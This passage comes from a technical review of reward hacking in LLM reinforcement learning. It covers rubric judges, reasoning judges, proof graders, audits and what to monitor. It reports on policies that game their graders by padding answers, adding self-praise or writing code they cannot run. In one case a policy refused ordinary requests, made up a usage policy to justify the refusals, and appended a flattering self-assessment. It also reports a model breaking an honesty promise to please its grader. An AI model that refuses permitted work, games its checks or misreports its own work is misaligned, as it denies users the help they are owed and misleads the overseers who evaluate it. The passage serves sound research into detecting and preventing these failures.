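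The 65% is the share of new credits that were wrong, not the share of all reward. That share rises as genuine improvements run out, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. But an outside test confirms that the weak judge did harm. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. The researchers ran each configuration only once, although 14B and 32B policies showed about the same rise in wrong credits under the weak medical judge.

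They also used language models to describe 53,447 wrong credits and classify them by cause. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of a compound criterion, as in the violet example. In 35% the judge credited the answer with stating something it had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29% the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Such errors are harder to spot than the empty responses that fool judges who have an answer key, because the policy is writing real answers that sound relevant. Splitting compound criteria into single claims would probably prevent some of them.

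The time a policy takes to find a judge's weakness varies widely. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward. One judge scored each output by its rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the output contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health.

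In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, possibly because it rarely produced the features the bias rewarded on those tasks. The policy tended to begin exploiting a bias sooner when good answers already contained the feature fairly often, since training then reinforced the feature along with the quality. On the instruction-following data, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116 but the bonus for self-praise only at step 478, so monitoring that ended at step 400 would have missed the second. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the policy trained without a planted bias.

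### Why a better judge does not repair the rubric

The strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment made few errors, yet the policy's answers seem to have got worse. When the panel of three models compared answers from before and after training using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

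The make-up of the rubrics suggests why. Across 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% to criteria that require correctness or the absence of something undesirable. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims.

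Even a perfect judge would not have prevented this, because it would still have scored answers only on the rubric's criteria. Suppose that each extra sentence has a one-in-ten chance of meeting another criterion and a one-in-ten chance of containing an error that no criterion covers. The judge correctly gives credit for the criterion but cannot deduct for the error. Each added sentence then raises the reward on average, so GRPO reinforces longer answers even if the errors make them worse overall.

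Replacing the weak judge with the strong one roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

These preferences come from language models, not doctors. The judges also had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have favoured the untrained model. But LLM judges usually prefer longer answers, so their strong preference for the shorter ones is hard to dismiss. The rising HealthBench score is also inconclusive, because about three quarters of the benchmark's weight rewards answers for containing something, which leaves much the same gap as in the training rubrics.

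Better rubrics are the obvious remedy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench after training with rubrics written from reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubric writer had no reference. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. That may make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalize an error that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific undesirable features or changing the weights, but did not test either.

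### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to improve a judge is to let it reason at length before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on open-ended requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge, and its scores from 0 to 9 stood in for the intended reward. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while others first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each small judge supplied the reward for training a policy with up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the gold judge graded the resulting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

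Judges that gave only a score led to severe reward hacking at every judge size from 1.7B to 14B parameters. The policies received nearly the maximum score from the training judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Using larger judges only delayed the hacking. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

Accuracy on a fixed test would not have predicted the difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge beyond chance, where 100 is perfect.

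| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold judge's scores reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | No |

Longer reasoning also helped. Judges trained on reasoning that averaged about 43 tokens led to more hacking than those trained on about 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 gave the best results.

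The poor quality of the outputs weakens this case for reasoning judges. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their best policy, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to fool the gold judge as well. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and invented a usage policy that forbade them. It then marked the response as finished and added a favourable assessment of its own refusal, as though someone else had written it. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all followed this pattern. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter it, but failed.

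The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. When the researchers repeated the training with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of outputs, the resulting policy used similar tricks and scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3.

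The judge that learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning probably copied its blind spots too, so a policy that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. This would explain why policies trained with the other judges fooled only the judge they trained against. It can't be the whole explanation, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A second language model is not a safe substitute for the intended reward, even if it is much larger than the training judge. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

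An agent that acts through software can overwhelm a judge in a similar way, even when the judge is only one part of the scorer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of correct actions that people prepared. A program checks exact details like the identity of the email, and an LLM judge checks free text.

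When the researchers used an early version of this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit the LLM judge in search tasks. The only action that counts in these tasks is the final message to the user, so success depends heavily on the judge. The agent filled its message with increasingly complex code that contained no meaningful information, and the judge accepted it. The researchers added a check of the message's style that works the same way for every task, and they report that it prevented hacking in later experiments.

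In a test on 450 human-labelled sets of agent actions, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% of those accepted by an LLM judge with the same criteria but no exact checks. Combining exact checks with a judge makes a scorer more accurate. However, the 450 examples came from agents doing the benchmark, so the 99% doesn't show how accurate the verifier would be against an agent trained to exploit it.

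### Graders for written proofs

A fixed judge's error rates can drift during training because the policy's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The same judge rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest. These measurements come from outside reinforcement learning, but a policy that improves during training would probably cause a similar shift.

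One response is to keep retraining the judge on the policy's latest work. DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, where learned graders are the main alternative to formal verifiers. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs. A complete, rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a grader to list the faults in a proof and score it. The grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians'.

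A grader could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing faults to justify it. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate the grader's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis full of invented faults received little reward even if the score was right. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the training reward, the improvement may be smaller than the ratings suggest.

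The policy that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which depends on whether the policy predicted the grader's score and described the faults accurately. A worthless proof can therefore receive 0.24 if the self-assessment is accurate, but receives nothing if the self-assessment rates it as perfect.

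As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find. To label new proofs, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each one and used the meta-verifier to check every reported fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof got that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof got a 1. DeepSeek sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels. DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with expert judgments but gives no figures.

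The system generated many proofs for each problem and revised them until one passed 64 separate checks or the system ran out of rounds. According to mathematicians who assessed the final proofs, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

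Smaller models can learn from such graders too. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model first on proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by GRPO with a separate marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the schemes, which award up to seven points for intermediate results, list claims that earn nothing, and cap the score for certain omissions. These deductions cover some of what rubrics for open-ended answers tend to leave out. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the model scored 40% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs and 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro, when allowed up to two million tokens per problem.

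The best independent test took place at the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked the proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). One of its three models had trained with a reward similar to DeepSeek's, but without the self-assessment part. The system used no formal prover and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The four proofs that its graders had accepted unanimously all earned full marks. On the other two problems, both the system's own graders and a jury of models from other companies gave more credit than the official graders did, which would have raised the overall score to about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share.

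They also measured the trade-off between strict and lenient grading on 300 difficult proofs, treating the outside jury's verdict as the truth. The table shows some of their results, with J calculated from the two error rates as before.

| Grading rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 votes | 31.6% | 22.8% | 0.46 |
| Two specialist models, 12 of 16 votes | 25.4% | 30.9% | 0.44 |
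| Two specialist models, 14 of 16 votes | 17.0% | 59.4% | 0.24 |
| Two specialist models, 16 of 16 votes | 1.1% | 81.3% | 0.18 |

The competition used the strictest rule because a wrong acceptance ends the search for a proof, while a wrong rejection only delays it. The same rule would work poorly as a training reward, since it would reject most of the correct proofs on a set this hard. A developer might still prefer it to a lenient rule if the policy could learn to write wrong proofs that the lenient rule accepts.

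Assigning partial credit is even harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to produce 48 flawed solutions. Agreement between two human graders was 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect and larger differences count more heavily. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that closely. The two graders gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, so their grades are a somewhat noisy standard. Errors planted by people may also differ from those that a policy learns to hide.

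Extra votes can't remove an error that all the graders make. In Moshkov and colleagues' experiment, the strictest rule accepted 25 proofs, one of which rested on an invalid symmetry argument. An explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion, and the outside jury gave it 0 out of 7. The three Nemotron models had given it full marks in all 24 of their judgments.

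## Auditing a scorer before and during training

The blind spot that the three Nemotron models shared came to light only because an outside jury checked the proofs they had accepted. A developer who plans to use a scorer as a reward needs a similar check, preferably before training. The experiments below suggest a procedure:

1. Collect outputs that the scorer might wrongly accept, and measure how often it accepts each kind.
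2. Sample from the policy to see how often it already produces each kind.
3. Test whether the scorer ranks better outputs above worse ones, and whether it tends to score too high or too low.
4. During training, check a sample of the rewarded outputs by some means other than the scorer.

### Why an error rate is not enough

Egashira and colleagues injected errors into the checker used to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Both models started at about 20% accuracy on sums of decimal numbers and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers, or randomly rejecting 50% of right ones, mostly just slowed their learning. The researchers then made the checker accept every output that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi's figures, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With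 a clean checker, it reached 85.6%.

The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. In the first case, the policy opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. In the second, it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure the conditional advantage of a pattern, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the pattern would have under a perfect scorer. In a group of four outputs, two of them right, a perfect scorer gives each right output an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a word appears in both right outputs and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong output, it is −1.

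When the experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive advantage could still spread, because the policy learned them along with right answers. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to die out and did no harm.

A lower error rate can make the outcome worse. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting them on only one side reduced the checker's errors at first, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate. In contrast, a checker that rejected every answer in English initially rejected almost all right answers, but this only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language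 detector by repeating words.

### Which flaw the policy will exploit first

A policy can't learn to exploit a flaw that it never triggers, so an audit has to measure the policy as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues combine the two measurements in a number called exposure. If each training step uses N outputs, then

exposure = N × (share of outputs that show the pattern) × (judge's false positive rate on it)

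which is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step. Suppose that N is 256. A pattern that makes up 2% of the outputs and fools the judge 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns 1.2. A developer who tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner.

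To test this prediction, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges in 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps. They chose one string from each of 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response, such as lone symbols, opening phrases and bare claims to be correct. They submitted each string to every judge as the answer to 471 problems and counted how often the judge accepted it.

The base policy produced such responses only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, too rarely for it to learn to exploit them in a short run, so the researchers added them through fine-tuning. They made three starting policies by fine-tuning the base policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each string replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers. They rotated these percentages so that each string was rare in one policy and common in another. They then sampled each starting policy to measure how often it produced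 each pattern.

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

Exposure's advantage was less clear in predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. On a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%, exposure scored 97% and the false positive rate alone scored 94%. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 38% as a predictor.

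The audit takes little compute. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples from each policy for each set of problems, about 5% of the outputs of one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is probably below 3 in 4,000, or fewer than 0.2 such outputs per step of 256. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In the example, the exposure of 3.1 is above that level and the exposure of 1.2 is below it, but the level would probably be lower in a longer run because rewards accumulate. The patterns that became established had first received between 234 and 804 rewards.

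Blocking a single pattern gave little protection. In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern and recorded in advance which other pattern they expected the policy to exploit first. They were right in three of the runs. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had previously exploited, it began to exploit another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

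### Why hard prompts are more dangerous

Lyu and colleagues trained on a set of hard problems, which the base policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Among the runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Suppose that the judge accepts one output in a group of eight. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the accepted output has an advantage of

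(1 − 0.125) / 0.354 = 2.47

If the judge accepts only one of the eight outputs, that output has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted output has an advantage of only 0.54. An exploit therefore moves the policy more than four times as far when nothing else in the group earns a reward. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven, as Lyu and colleagues do. Dividing by eight gives 2.65 and 0.58.) In the actual runs, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

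A trick must also earn more than the policy's ordinary attempts, as the empty headings did. The one wrong prediction in the blocking experiment seems to have failed because the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, hardly more than the 26% for ordinary outputs. Ordinary attempts may earn less on harder problems, so a developer who moves a policy to such problems should repeat the audit, even if the judge stays the same.

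The evidence for exposure comes from a single small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and known patterns. In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the three control runs without them showed no exploitation. A more realistic test used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure still identified the first one exploited in all six runs. Exposure doesn't predict what happens later, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually displaced the first.

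A fixed list of patterns also goes out of date. Qwen3.8-27B accepts almost none of the 14 strings, so Lyu and colleagues calculated an exposure of less than 0.17 and didn't train against that model. But passing a test with old strings is weak evidence of safety, so an audit of a current judge should include a new automated search like the one by Li and colleagues.

### Whether the scorer ranks outputs correctly

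Exposure works for recognisable tricks, but it is harder to apply when the policy gives a real answer and the scorer rewards the wrong things in it, as rubric judges often do. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses two other measures. Selection error is the probability that a scorer scores the worse of two outputs higher when they differ in true quality, with tied scores counting as half an error. The signed gap is the average of the reward given minus the intended reward. A scorer is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

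Suppose three answers deserve 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the scorer gives them 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4. It puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order, so its selection error is 0.33. Its signed gap is (0 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = +0.23. A scorer that gave every answer 0.2 less than it deserved would have a signed gap of −0.2 but no selection error. It would do no harm under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score.

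Arunkumar and colleagues tested these measures on a task where a program can compute the intended reward exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy must explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. Only 124,416 combinations of feature values exist, so a program can determine which features matter in each case. The intended reward is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named features that matter) and recall (the share of a minimal sufficient set of features that the explanation names), with small penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

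The researchers then degraded this scorer in various ways, audited each version on prepared explanations, and trained a 4B model against it for 150 steps. The intended reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two runs.

| Scorer | Selection error | Intended reward after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improves |
| Checks only whether the named features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked by padding |
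| Checks only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 | Hacked by padding |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 | Stops learning |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Noise dilutes the signal |
| Confuses some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |

Padding explanations with unnecessary features is the clearest case of reward hacking. A scorer that checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision never penalizes an explanation for naming too many. In the first run against this scorer, its reward reached 0.940 on new cases while the intended reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation named eight features when three settled the decision. If those three are the only ones that matter, the explanation has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it should score about 0.55, but the scorer gives it the maximum score.

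The scorer that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage. Almost every output stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. To account for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied each scorer's selection error by the share of steps in which rewards differed within a group. The product closely tracked the loss of intended reward. For a given product, optimistic scorers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

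They fitted this relationship after the first set of runs, and only part of it replicated. In ten runs with other software, models and settings, the scorer that ignored padding always caused some loss, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Optimistic scorers again did more harm, although the interval for the ratio ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The measures seem useful for ranking candidate scorers, but not for predicting how much a run will lose.

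An LLM judge did well in the same experiment. At the start of training, it gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations that deserved 0.731, so the researchers informally expected hacking. But its selection error was only 0.090, and the policy finished at 0.865, about the same as the exact scorer's average of 0.871. This was a single run, and the judge only had to recognise which features an explanation named.

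For most tasks, no program can compute the intended reward, but a developer can still create pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The developer can take good answers, add irrelevant material, remove a necessary step or insert a false claim, and count how often the judge prefers the damaged version. For a medical rubric like the one Mahmoud and colleagues studied, adding plausible but false sentences would be a particularly relevant test.

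### False positives that did no measurable harm

Some false positives are harmless, even systematic ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Programs earned a reward for passing the original tests (about three per task) in half of the runs, and for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other half. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds.

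The policy trained with the weaker tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks, which Zhang scored with the larger test set, it did 0.20 points worse. The 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

A simple audit showed where the false positives would occur. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger set. Tasks ranked in much the same order by this share as by false positives during training, with a correlation of 0.80. On the tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives.

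Not all of these false positives were real errors, because the larger test set also has faults. Zhang inspected all 2,821 and confirmed that about 48% were wrong programs. These look like ordinary programming mistakes rather than reward hacking, and the untrained model already made the same kinds. Their share didn't grow over 400 steps. It also didn't grow over 800 steps in a follow-up with two other small models, although the follow-up could have missed a moderate rise in one of them.

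This is probably because no single trick worked across tasks. A program that passes three test inputs for one problem by luck earns nothing on the next problem, whereas an empty heading could fool a judge on almost any question. When right and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they also earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor the wrong ones. The result may not extend to larger models or longer training. Code tests can also have loopholes that work on every task, such as a way to end the program before the tests run, and a policy could learn to exploit one.

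### What to log during a run

A developer can't tell from a scorer's records alone, however detailed, whether the scorer has accepted wrong outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same scorer, prompts and starting policy. In one, every accepted output is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The scorer gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same outputs, updates and logs, and no program that reads only those logs can tell the cases apart. A sudden drop in output length is informative only because a person already knows that a solution can't be five words long.

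Moya and colleagues illustrate the danger with a task in which the model must replace a series of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were right. The researchers first taught Qwen2-0.5B a mixture of right, wrong and hint-copying answers, then trained it with GRPO. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but its true accuracy was only 2.2%.

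They then added an independent check of some or all of the accepted answers. Their method lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the check finds, while removing any part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2% when they checked a quarter. This shows that an audit can correct a training run as well as diagnose it, though a real audit would probably achieve less because the task was artificial and the checks never made a mistake.

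Even a small sample of accepted outputs is useful for monitoring. If a developer checks 200 and finds no errors, the true share of errors is probably below 1.5%. If 10 are wrong, it is probably between about 2% and 8%. Beyond this check, the experiments suggest logging the following:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a sample of accepted outputs | It falls while the reward rises |
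| Accuracy of a sample of rejected outputs | The scorer refuses more right answers as the policy improves |
| Share of groups in which every output earns the same reward | A sudden rise, especially on hard prompts |
| Output length and KL divergence from the starting model | A sudden change, as in the collapse into empty headings |
| Frequency of each pattern from the audit | A steady rise |
| Number of facts, reasons or list items per answer | Growth with no gain in independently measured quality |

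Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the scorer's false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, as a sign that training is going well. Checks need to be frequent and continue throughout the run, because most collapses in Li and colleagues' repeated runs had locked in within about 170 steps, while some of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted took effect much later.

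Language models can help with the reading. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs in that planted-bias experiment. In another experiment, on coding agents, an LLM detector did poorly on hacks that depended on the meaning of the code. None of these checks measures how much the reward itself contributed to an improvement. Measuring that requires control runs, for instance with random rewards.

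If monitoring reveals a problem, occasional use of a trusted scorer may rescue the run. When Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a perfect one on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker and learned to combine it with right answers.

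### What hacking can leave in the model

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models that learned to hack in the company's training environments became misaligned more broadly. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the effect at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The effect they found seems limited. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that misalignment rates were low on all but one evaluation and that the error bars were fairly wide.

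One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to hack in defiance of its instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests a variant that tries to instil this idea by fine-tuning models on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The models then trained on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so they could pass only by cheating. The paper reports that the documents did not prevent broader misalignment.

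A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that fine-tunes two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers want the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whom the model follows. The method gave the right answer on three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the users or the developers.

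One study tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

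Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. That training rewarded cheating directly, so the increase may be larger than an accidental flaw in a judge would cause. Zhang suggests that passing weak tests by mistake may not have the same effect as cheating, but did not test this.

If the effect carries over, repairing the scorer partway through a run may not be enough. A reward-seeking model could behave well on the repaired scorer, and on any later test it detects, while still pursuing reward. Returning to a checkpoint from before the hacking began seems safer than continuing to train a model that has already learned to exploit its reward.

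## Finding out whether the reward taught the model anything

A training run can show no sign of hacking and end with a higher benchmark score even though its reward contained no information about which outputs were good. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards (J = 0) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

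### Gains from useless rewards

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems and changed only the reward rule. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | An output earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
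| Incorrect | its answer matches that most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss succeeds | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer box that isn't empty | 13.8 |

The probability of the random reward mattered little. Even when only one output in a thousand received it, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points.

The random, incorrect and format rewards rarely helped other model families. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards clearly beat the others on the 2025 AIME contest, whose problems are newer than the model. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

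The researchers traced part of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the result. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

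Code can't explain all of the gains, however. When the researchers gave no reward to answers that contained Python, rewarding format stopped helping, but rewarding incorrect answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

### Clipping as the source of the signal

A random reward favours no habit, so some other part of the training must be favouring one. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far one batch of outputs can change the model. The training program often makes several updates from the same batch. Clipping cancels any further push upwards once a token's probability exceeds about 1.2 times its value at the start of the batch, and any further push downwards once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

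*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses numbers to show how this could favour likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Between them, random pushes up and down cancel out. Above 0.6 only downward pushes remain, and below 0.4 only upward ones, so the token has no overall tendency to rise or fall. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Training pushes it back up if it falls below 0.68, but no probability can reach 1.02, so there is no corresponding push back down. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to write becomes more likely.

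Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three different ways, and the reliable gain disappeared. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, two algorithms without clipping, RLoo and REBEL, left accuracy flat, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO, without a language model, on a choice between two equally good actions, and it drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start.

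Chen, Li and colleagues reject this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the main part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often rose in runs without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

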